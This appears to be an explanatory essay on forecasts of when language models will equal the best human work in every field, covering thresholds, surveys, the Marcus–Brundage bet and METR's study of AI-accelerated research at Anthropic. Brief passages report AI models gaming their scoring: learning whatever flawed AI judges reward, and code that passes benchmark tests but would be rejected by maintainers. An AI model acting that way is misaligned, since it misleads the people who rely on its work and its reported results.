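# When language models might match the full range and depth of human thought

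## What is being forecast

Language models are computer programs that produce text. Since about 2018 they have gone from finishing sentences to writing software, essays and mathematical proofs on request. Informed people disagree by decades over when, if ever, these models will equal the best human work in every field of thought, including literature, philosophy, mathematics and the sciences. Some expect it within a few years, others around the middle of the century or later. Some think language models cannot do it without some other kind of system, and a few think they already have. Much of this disagreement is about evidence, but some of it arises only because forecasters use the same name for different events.

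### How a language model comes by its abilities

A language model is built around a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token that might come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, engineers feed it a large collection of books, web pages, scientific papers and program code. At each position they compute a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually followed. The penalty is about 0.7 if *p* was one half and about 4.6 if *p* was one in a hundred. An automatic procedure then slightly adjusts the network's numbers in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, repeating this over trillions of tokens.

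Predicting text well takes much more than grammar. The next line of a chess commentary depends on the position on the board, and the last line of a proof depends on the argument. Because the training text covers nearly everything people have written about, pretraining gives a model competence in many fields at once. But pretraining also has a limit, since it teaches the model to match good and bad text alike. For example, the best prediction after the first page of a mediocre novel is a mediocre second page.

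Later training stages change how the model uses what it has learned. Engineers usually train it on examples of instructions and good responses, then use reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a person or a program scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A computer can easily and objectively verify a program with tests or a proof in a formal language, but it has no comparable way to check whether a novel is profound. On tasks that a computer can check, reinforcement learning can help a model find solutions that were not in its training text.

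Since late 2024 the leading models have also written out long working before they answer. A network does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so a model that writes ten thousand tokens of working uses far more computation on a problem than one that answers immediately. The model can also try an approach, find an error and start again. Developers use reinforcement learning to make this working more effective, and it helps most where mistakes are easy to recognise.

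### Range, depth and originality

Range is the number of fields in which a model can work. Depth is how close it comes, within a field, to the best human work, including in originality. A bold forecast about range can imply little about depth. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, who judged models' work on more than 6,000 text-based work tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend holds, they expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030. But their standard for success is "minimally sufficient quality", which is enough for a usable memo but not for a poem of much value.

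The forecast also depends on which humans the model has to match. Most adults don't write poetry, so beating the average adult at it is easy. Even among professionals, the gap between the typical and the best is wide, but a model can match the best in one area before it matches the typical professional in every area. Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, gave a 40% chance that by the end of 2028 AI systems would outperform most human mathematicians in all areas of research. They gave an 85% chance that by the end of 2029 an AI would write a number theory paper good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. The extra year explains some of the difference. The rest is because the paper requires depth in only one area, while weakness in any area of mathematics would make the first prediction false.

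The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden supplied the usual terms for describing originality in *The Creative Mind* (1990). An idea may be new to the person who has it, as when a student rediscovers a theorem, or new to history, if nobody has had it before. Boden also sorted creativity by how the idea comes about. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a poetic image does. Exploratory creativity finds something new within an existing style or set of rules, such as another fugue or an untried line in a chess opening. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, allowing ideas that were impossible under the old ones. Examples include Schoenberg abandoning the home key and mathematicians dropping Euclid's axiom about parallel lines.

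Most good novels and most publishable theorems are probably exploratory. But the best human work over a century or two also includes transformations, so a model that never produced one would fall short of full depth, however polished its output. It is hard to establish that a language model's idea is historically new, because the training text is so large that an apparently fresh solution may already be in it. An evaluator has to search for the solution there before crediting the model with originality.

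The forecast concerns the quality of the work, not the thinking behind it. Boden distinguished whether a computer could produce things that appear creative from whether it could really be creative, and a forecaster needs to answer only the first question. A jury can compare two novels without deciding whether either author understands anything or is conscious. But it still needs to know how much of the work a person did and whether the model copied it.

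### The thresholds that forecasters use

Few forecasters ask about "the full range and depth of human thought" in those words; they use their own thresholds. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey for the research project AI Impacts, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers about two of these: high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is about tasks, and full automation of labour, which is about occupations. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many definitions. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) tie it mainly to economically valuable work.

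Other thresholds come from people who study how far AI could speed up AI research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the term "automated coder" for an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding (*Q2.5 2026 timelines update uplift and revenue*, 2026). A superhuman AI researcher is roughly the equivalent for research, where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt introduced a threshold called top-expert-dominating AI. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D* (2024), he judges that AI research could probably be fully automated at a lower level of capability than this.

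| Threshold | What machines must be able to do | What that demands of creative work |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers | Novels, music and theorems all count, though the comparison is with "human workers" and not expressly with the best of them |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation, on the same terms | The whole job of a novelist or mathematician, which includes choosing what to work on |
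| AGI, in the economic sense | Most economically valuable work, at or above human level | Possibly nothing, since literature and pure mathematics are a small part of paid work |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All of AI research and development | Originality in one science, and none in literature or philosophy |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks, at least as well as the best human professionals | The best work in every field, unless "virtually all" leaves the field out |

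Top-expert-dominating AI is the closest match to the question of range and depth, but the weak point in its definition is the word "virtually". A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog compared forecasting it to predicting when spaceships will go "almost" at the speed of light, where 99% is much harder than 98%. The objection matters here because a model allowed to fail two tasks in a hundred could qualify without being able to write great novels, and so without the depth that the name implies.

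Respondents to the HLMI question had to ignore any aspect of a task in which being human is an intrinsic advantage (the survey's example is acceptance as a jury member) and to consider feasibility, not adoption. In the arts, this means that a public preference for human authors does not count against machines. The wording does not settle whether respondents should also ignore any value a memoir gains from its author having lived the life it describes.

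The survey also included narrower milestones. One was writing a novel or story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list, which measures sales. Another was choosing and proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals. The mathematics milestone comes much closer to testing depth, because finding something worth proving is a large part of a mathematician's originality.

The same label can also refer to different standards. In their list of common definitions, Sarma and colleagues use HLMI for an older and easier standard, the ability to carry out most human professions as well as a typical human. They also describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, although the survey question told respondents to consider feasibility alone. Grace and colleagues concede that some respondents may have misread the question in the same way. The survey's dates for HLMI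 and full automation ought to be quoted together, because they are far apart even though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. The 2024 round put even odds on HLMI by 2042 and on full automation only by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

Forecasters often start from two measures of existing models. The first is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length here means the time a skilled human needs. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* extrapolates this measure. The second is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model that the research institute Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks, or standard tests.

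### How to read a timeline

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years rather than naming one. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The middle date is his median, meaning he thinks AGI is as likely as not to exist by then. He is not predicting that it will arrive in 2034 itself, since the probability between his first two dates averages less than four percentage points a year. His probabilities are more spread out at later dates, with seven years between the first two dates and eleven between the last two. The final 25% covers everything after 2045, including the possibility that AGI never arrives. His forecast implies roughly a one-in-three chance that AGI will not exist by the end of 2040.

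A survey has to build such a curve from a few answers. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability. To each person's three points they fitted a gamma distribution, a curve that starts at zero and can have a long right-hand tail. The result is a function *Fᵢ(t)*, the probability that person *i* gives to arrival by year *t*. They then took the mean over all *N* people,

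*F(t)* = (1/*N*) Σ *Fᵢ(t)*,

and the 50% date is the year in which *F(t)* reaches one half. This differs from lining up everyone's own median and taking the middle one, which is the usual meaning of "the median expert". Both steps, the fitting and the averaging, call for judgement, as Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out. Wording matters more than one would hope. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied years, and the other half received fixed years and supplied probabilities. In 2023 the first format put even odds on HLMI in 17 years and the second in 34.

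Many timelines are also conditional. Respondents to the HLMI question must assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", and other forecasters assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Suppose someone gives top-expert-dominating AI a 50% chance by 2032 if nobody slows development and a 20% chance if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown has a one-in-four chance. The overall probability by 2032 is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.425, so the unconditional median falls after 2032, and two people who hold these same beliefs can publish different dates if only one of them assumes no slowdown.

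A condition can also raise a probability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study in which superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting skills) gave an 8% chance that AI would compress six years' worth of progress into two. Their estimate rose to 18% for scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

A forecast may be about when a capability first exists or when it spreads. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely deployed and when it has measurable effects on society. Alexander gives only even odds that fewer than ten years will pass between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. Matching the best human work is a capability, so a largely unchanged economy is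 weak evidence that AI cannot do it.

### A worked example: the Marcus–Brundage bet

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, sets out the terms of a bet between Gary Marcus, a scientist and noted sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October and expects fast progress. If AI systems can perform at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is above ten in eleven, about 91%. Marcus needs to think only that his chance is above one in eleven, so the bet is much weaker evidence of what he expects.

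A panel that both men accept will decide the outcome. It has broad discretion and may take months. The judges should consider what is feasible with modest resources, suggested as a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. A task does not count as failed merely because nobody has built a system for it. Some tailoring to individual tasks is acceptable, but using ten completely separate systems is not.

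Marcus and Brundage describe four of the tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as needing expert ability and four as pushing the limits of the most proficient humans. They do not say which task belongs to which level, so the levels below are based on the assumption that the list runs in that order. The last column gives methods that a panel could use.

| Task, in brief | Likely level | How a panel could decide |
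|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes | Ordinary adult | Questions on an unreleased film, with human viewers for comparison |
| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult | The same, with an unpublished novel |
| Write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts | Ordinary adult | Fact-checkers and obituary editors |
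| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Ordinary adult | Unreleased games |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | A search for every citation, then ratings by lawyers |
| Build bug-free software of more than 10,000 lines for a non-expert | Expert | Hidden tests and an outside audit |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction | Best humans | Blind reading against recent finalists |
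| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Best humans | Blind reading against nominated scripts |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries | Best humans | Replication, then the opinion of specialists |
| Turn published proofs into a form that software can verify | Best humans | A proof-checking program |

The books, the screenplays and the discoveries test depth. Formalising a proof takes rare skill but does not test depth in the same way, because someone else has already had the idea. Brundage can miss two tasks and still win, so he needs at least one of the three that test depth, and one is enough if everything else succeeds. A win would therefore not by itself show that models had matched the best novelists. He could also lose even if a model wrote a masterpiece, if the systems failed at films, video games and bug-free code.

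The formalising task is the easiest to judge because a program can check every step of a proof, though a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper's theorem means. After a mathematician raised concerns about the original wording, the two men restricted the task to proofs that build on existing libraries of formal mathematics, and required 20 successes on 20 papers from different areas.

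To judge the books, a panel might commission ten novels from a model, mix them with recent prize finalists and ordinary published fiction, remove the names and have experienced jurors rank them all. Jurors disagree about human novels too, so the panel would compare the model's scores with the finalists'. The panel should read all ten, because someone who picks the best of a thousand drafts has done part of an author's work, and the terms call for "little or no human involvement". The jurors would also need to check for borrowing from existing books. Even a well-run test would measure what good readers think of a book within a few months, and some of what people mean by depth shows only over years of rereading.

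Screenplays allow a similar comparison, and the exact standard matters a lot. Ren and Khoja gave a 70% chance that an AI would write a full film script by early 2028, but the script only has to be "pretty good" and more or less comparable to a big-budget studio film. The same script could meet their standard and still fall short of Marcus and Brundage's.

Discoveries are even harder to judge. Other laboratories can often find out fairly soon whether a result is true. But scientists usually can't tell whether it shifts a paradigm (which is close to Boden's transformational creativity) until others have built on it, and Nobel committees often wait decades to award a prize. A panel meeting in early 2028 would have to ask specialists to predict how important a finding will be, so the bet would depend partly on another forecast.

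Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage both say that eight successes in their bet would be strong evidence of generality, the G in AGI. A reader replied under the post that the books, screenplays and discoveries go well past AGI and verge on superintelligence. On the economic definition of AGI the reader is right, since hardly any human could do even one of the three. Early in 2025, 54 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*). On related questions with a later deadline of 2030, the site's forecasts were 99% that AI would be able to answer questions about a novel and 90% that it would be able to formalise proofs.

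## The case for a few years

Several people who expect language models to match the best human work within a few years run the companies that build them. One is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. He expected it to be able to prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. That is close to the full range and depth of human thought, though it doesn't cover every field, and an extremely good novel may not be as good as the best.

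Amodei thought such a system might come as early as 2026, and Anthropic later predicted one by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, put the chance of that at around 6%. The low estimate has held up better, since in October 2026 Anthropic's models still could not, on their own, make the most important contributions to training a new model.

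Other laboratories give somewhat later dates for different milestones. OpenAI aims to have, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance deep learning, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he still saw a roughly 50% chance of AI with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. He expected the natural sciences to take longer than coding or mathematics, because their results are harder to check.

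These dates deserve some skepticism because the people who give them raise money on the expectation of fast progress. But they also see new models months before anyone else. Until late 2026, outsiders had no good way to tell how much of their confidence came from financial interest and how much from what they had seen the models do.

### The feedback argument

An automated AI researcher may seem an odd route to great novels. People who expect one to lead to the other rely on a feedback argument, which goes like this:

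1. AI does part of the work of AI research, such as writing code and running experiments.
2. The research produces better AI, because a better training method gets more ability out of the same computer chips.
3. The better AI does more of the next round of research, and does it better.
4. The next improvement therefore comes sooner, unless improvements become harder to find faster than AI becomes better at finding them.

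AI already does some of the work of building AI. *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how this work has changed at Anthropic. Until 2023 its staff wrote code by hand. They then began copying snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 they used agents, which are models that can take actions on a computer, to edit whole files. Agents now run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. Anthropic calls the next stage, when agents could build and train models themselves, "closing the loop", and gives its date only as "20XX?".

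The loop speeds up if each doubling in the quality of AI software increases the pace of research by more than it increases the amount of research needed for the next doubling. It fades if the amount needed grows faster. Suppose AIs do nearly all the research, the number of chips stays fixed, and the first doubling takes 12 months. The AIs can then do twice as much research a month. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months, the third takes under seven, and all the later ones would fit within four years of the start. Some physical limit would stop the process long before that, but a great deal could happen first. If each doubling instead needs three times as much research as the last, the first three take 12, 18 and 27 months, and the loop fades.

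But researchers need chips to run experiments, so twice as many researchers sharing the same chips will not make twice as much progress. Let *d* be the factor by which each doubling gets harder, and let *a*, between 0 and 1, measure how much progress depends on research labour. Each doubling then takes *d*/2ᵃ times as long as the one before. With *d* at 1.5 and *a* at 1, doubling times shrink by a quarter, as above. With *a* at one half, they grow by 6%. So people who agree about nearly everything else can expect either an explosion or a gentle slowdown, depending on how much they think experiments matter.

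Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced a paper in July 2026 that models whether the feedback could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. Their entry appeared in METR's *Notes*, a series of informal research updates. Thomas Kwa had published a much slower forecast in the same series that February. His simplified model, with eight parameters, put 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. Someone can accept the feedback argument and still doubt that the feedback will have much effect by 2030.

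### METR's study of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the loop comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much of that speed came from AI. They published their report on 5 November.

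Anthropic let METR see far more than outsiders usually do. According to METR's list, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, this included benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of algorithmic efficiency, the amount of computation used in training, code output, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic turned down a few requests as too sensitive.

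METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Considering other evidence as well, most of the METR staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

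The estimate depends heavily on the newest models. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in its technical documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Three of these finished training between July and October. Anyone who looked only at public models would have seen a weaker acceleration, or could have argued there was none.

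METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, because Anthropic's compute kept growing but no faster than before. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is less sure about the beginning of the period, when it thinks other causes probably played a large part. Human researchers still direct the work, and most of the benefit comes from using AI as an assistant, though Anthropic's researchers did report "signs of life" in fully autonomous work on the most important parts of training.

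The result surprised people who had been following the question closely. In the spring, the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* had estimated a speed-up of about 1.6 times in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 1.4 at the start of the year, and engineering is only one part of research. Another forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, had forecast that research speed would double only around early 2028. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd had thought that AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. METR's own staff write that they would have expected diminishing returns and the dependence on ever more compute to prevent a large acceleration.

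#### How far to trust it

The biggest problem with the report is that the public cannot check it. METR gave Anthropic a full version of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

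METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose where they relied on missing evidence. But even with all the data, METR's and Anthropic's staff are unsure how to combine the evidence. They found no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that looked likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, but they say their view of the bottlenecks changed several times as they learned more. Readers who can't see the evidence should probably give that finding less weight than the measured scores.

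Hype is not a very good explanation of the November result, although Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month and stood to gain from an impression of rapid progress. The company had been playing the acceleration down, at least in two earlier reports. In its August risk report, Anthropic did not yet believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR reviewed that report and a private version of it, and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration. In May, METR (2026) had also found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its reassuring conclusion about the risk from automated research.

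The measurement covers less than the headlines suggest. Anthropic's index favours tasks whose answers a computer can check, which are the tasks where reinforcement learning works best. Even within software, good scores on such tasks can overstate a model's ability. METR researchers found in March that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. METR is unsure how far the acceleration extends to broader and less well-specified work.

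The comparison may also exaggerate the change if Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow, which METR considers possible. If the normal pace was a quarter faster than the one METR measured, 1.9 becomes about 1.5. METR says the comparison could also understate the change, because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

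In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

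A May survey of technical workers shows one way such answers go wrong. METR (2026) asked them about the value of their work as well as its speed, and they reported gains in value of only 1.4 to 2 times. Someone who uses AI to make twelve charts in the time one used to take is twelve times faster at making charts, but the gain in value is much smaller if only two of the charts were worth having.

Kwa (2026) tried to avoid relying on self-reports by starting from the amount of code merged at Anthropic. The company's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa argued from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. He had to assume that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which is doubtful when a machine writes it. Others at METR disagree with him.

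### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier five days after METR's report, which was the largest single reason for the change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group now gives a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028.

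They first separate AI's part of the acceleration from the rest and estimate it at 1.7 times. A simple calculation gives nearly the same number. If different causes of acceleration multiply together, AI's 80% share of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. The result is sensitive to both the total acceleration and AI's share of it. With the share still at 80%, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 becomes roughly 1.2 to 2.4. If AI caused only half of a doubling, its part is 1.4. METR is much more confident that AI caused most of the acceleration than that it caused 80% of it.

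Lifland and colleagues emphasise that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive. In the toy calculation, if *a* is one half, labour has to become almost three times as productive to speed up progress that much. The group estimates that the AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of runaway AI research.

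The group used several methods to estimate a date from this. One involves "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments worth running.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertain parameters | It leaves out any further speed-up from automation |
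| Extend staff reports of their productivity gains exponentially | Mid-2028 | Self-reports may run high, though growth could also be faster than exponential |
| Extend Anthropic's chart of how many research tasks AI does at each level of automation | Late 2027 | It also leaves out further speed-up, and doing more tasks may not mean doing the hardest ones |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up that each ECI point brings | December 2027 if the self-reports are accurate, July 2027 if there was no meaningful automation a year ago | Nobody knows how much automation there was a year ago |
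| Use a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 | It assumes that better software alone can produce runaway progress |
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match a 1.7 times speed-up now | February 2027 (median) | Very few runs match |

Five of the six methods point to 2027, but they overlap too much to count as separate confirmations. Most depend on data from one company, and more than one method uses the staff reports. Davidson's model also assumes that the feedback loop is strong enough to run away, which is the main thing in dispute.

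The February 2027 date needs the most caution. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November 2026. The group kept only the runs in which it happened and looked at what followed. This is the correct procedure if the model has the right structure and the world is one of its fast cases, but if the model itself is wrong, the surviving runs may have matched METR's number for reasons unrelated to Anthropic. The date moves later when the group also requires the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May. Lifland and colleagues say that they published quickly, may have made errors, and could not reach strong conclusions about why the model had failed.

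Forecasts of a few years don't rely only on an intelligence explosion, and the straight-line extrapolation of research taste doesn't require one, which strengthens the general case for a few years. If Anthropic keeps up a doubled pace, the four years to the end of 2030 will contain about eight years of progress at the 2024–2025 rate, and language models took about eight years to go from finishing sentences to proving theorems.

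### How strong is the loop?

One objection to the feedback argument is that laboratories are short of chips, not researchers. METR's findings weaken this objection, because progress sped up even though training compute grew no faster than before. But they don't rule it out, since Anthropic was still adding chips throughout, and a company might get a large gain from AI assistance before it runs out of useful experiments that it has the chips to run.

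Something other than AI assistance may have made progress faster. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. A new training method can raise the rate of progress for a while without any feedback from AI assistance. But METR's baseline runs to October 2025, so it already includes about a year of reasoning models. Reasoning models would have to have caused a further doubling on top of the gains they had already brought.

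The harder problem is that a doubling could occur with either a strong loop or a weak one. A good new tool can speed up research once without making it keep accelerating. The loop sustains itself only if each improvement in AI brings enough extra research to more than offset the greater difficulty of the next improvement.

Anthropic's self-reports leave the strength of the feedback loop very uncertain. If its staff really are 12 times as productive and progress has only doubled, each doubling of labour adds only about 21% to the pace of progress, because twelve is about three and a half doublings. Even mild diminishing returns would stop a loop that weak. If the polls are badly inflated and the true gain is threefold, each doubling of labour adds about 55%, and the loop could be strong enough to run away. So for the same doubling of progress, a smaller productivity gain implies a stronger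 loop. This calculation is rough, since not everyone at Anthropic uses the best model and October's productivity may show up in scores only months later. But it shows why a good measurement of productivity would be more valuable than another extrapolation.

The November evidence justifies a substantial move towards earlier dates for automated AI research. It is much less informative about what would follow.

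### From AI research to every field

An AI system could surpass humans at AI research and still be very bad at writing fiction. For models to match the best human work in every field, these automated researchers would have to find ways to train them on work that no computer can check.

An AI that beats the best human researchers might also help AI learn good judgement in other fields. Research taste is a matter of judgement, because nobody can verify in advance that an experiment is worth running. Such an AI would already have learned to judge well from slow and noisy evidence, and the methods that taught it might work elsewhere. Many AI researchers working at high speed could also study the problem directly, for instance by finding out how to learn more from each example, as people do when they learn to write novels from hundreds of books and a few good readers.

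AI research has a great advantage over most other fields because its experiments give results quickly. A researcher can train a small model with a new method and measure within hours or days whether it predicts text better. No similarly quick test exists for the quality of a novel. If people scored 100,000 machine-written novels and took eight hours to read each one, they would need 800,000 hours, or about 400 years of full-time work for one person. A laboratory could hire enough readers, but making AI research ten times faster would not make them read faster.

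The laboratory could use an AI judge instead, but it would have to show that the judge agrees with the best human readers, including about books unlike any they have read. Reinforcement learning makes this harder, because it rewards whatever the judge scores highly. If the judge mistakes ornate prose for good prose, the model will learn to write ornately. Philosophy has a similar problem, made worse because experts often disagree about which arguments succeed. In the laboratory sciences, a model can produce a brilliant idea overnight, but testing it can still take months because cells have to grow.

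Companies will also decide what their automated researchers work on, and improvements in software, drug design and office work bring in far more money than improvements in poetry. A very capable general system might still become a great poet as a side effect. Otherwise, matching the full depth of human thought by 2030 would require a deliberate effort to improve less profitable abilities such as poetry.

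Lifland and colleagues pass over some of this difficulty when they also describe top-expert-dominating AI as AI that can automate all white-collar work. A machine could do every office job without being able to write a novel worth rereading. Their 35–65% forecast is easier to believe for office work than for literature and philosophy. Even for office work, the forecast leaves little time between the superhuman researcher, which they expect during 2027, and a system that surpasses experts in almost every field.

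The 2030 deadline is easier to meet. If automated AI research has an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and then a 50% chance of producing the best work in every field within two years, the chance of full range and depth by the end of 2030 is about 40%, plus a little for other routes. If the second probability is 25% instead, the total falls to about 20%. METR's study provides almost no evidence for choosing between 50% and 25%.

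All these figures assume that development continues at full speed. In September, Amodei called on the industry to improve AI more slowly, and Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause before they build a superhuman researcher. If companies do either, powerful AI will arrive later than forecast, even if the forecasters are right about the technology.

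## The case for decades

Many AI researchers think machines won't match people at everything until the 2040s or later, even if nobody deliberately slows development. Their survey answers are the best-known evidence for long timelines. But the dates depend so heavily on how the questions are worded that the reasons for expecting slow progress probably matter more.

### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers four times, inviting people who had recently published at leading AI conferences and journals. The 2023 round drew on six venues instead of two and had 2,778 participants, about four times as many as the round before. For the latest round, in December 2024, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. According to Portfolio, it analysed 1,580 of these replies after removing those from people it had invited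 by mistake. It published the results only in September 2026.

| Round | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | More than 60 years after HLMI |
| 2022 | 2060 (2059 as first published) | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

In 2016, forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 45 years, and by the end of 2024 they expected it in 18. The forecast date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, after the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4. A group whose forecasts keep moving in the same direction has probably not moved them far enough.

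The people who replied may not be typical. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, but people with strong views about AI may still have been more likely to answer. The 2024 round probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, who see new models first, because those companies now publish less at the venues that AI Impacts draws on. Answers also varied with background more than they would if they came only from technical knowledge. In 2023, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

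Grace and colleagues also asked in 2023 when machines would be able to do 39 narrower tasks, with around 250 people estimating each one. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year of deciding to. Respondents gave at least even odds that by 2028 a machine could produce a song that listeners could not tell from a new one by a star such as Taylor Swift, and that by about 2033 one could write a novel or story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list. They put even odds more than ten years away for six tasks, including proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, at 22 years, and researching and writing a high-quality machine learning paper, at 19.

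The researchers expected a machine to write a bestseller more than a decade before it could do publishable mathematics. That makes sense if they thought of a bestseller as competent commercial fiction. Nobody asked them when a machine would write a novel as good as the best, but they expected HLMI long after a bestseller, so they could have expected such a novel to come much later too.

### Two dates for nearly the same event

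In the 2024 round, the date for full automation of labour is 56 years after the date for HLMI. It should be no later, since machines that could do every task could presumably do every job.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption, so people who expect a war or a collapse in funding might give later dates for occupations. Some may think of occupations as physical work, or estimate when employers will adopt machines. The questions also come in a different order. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated.

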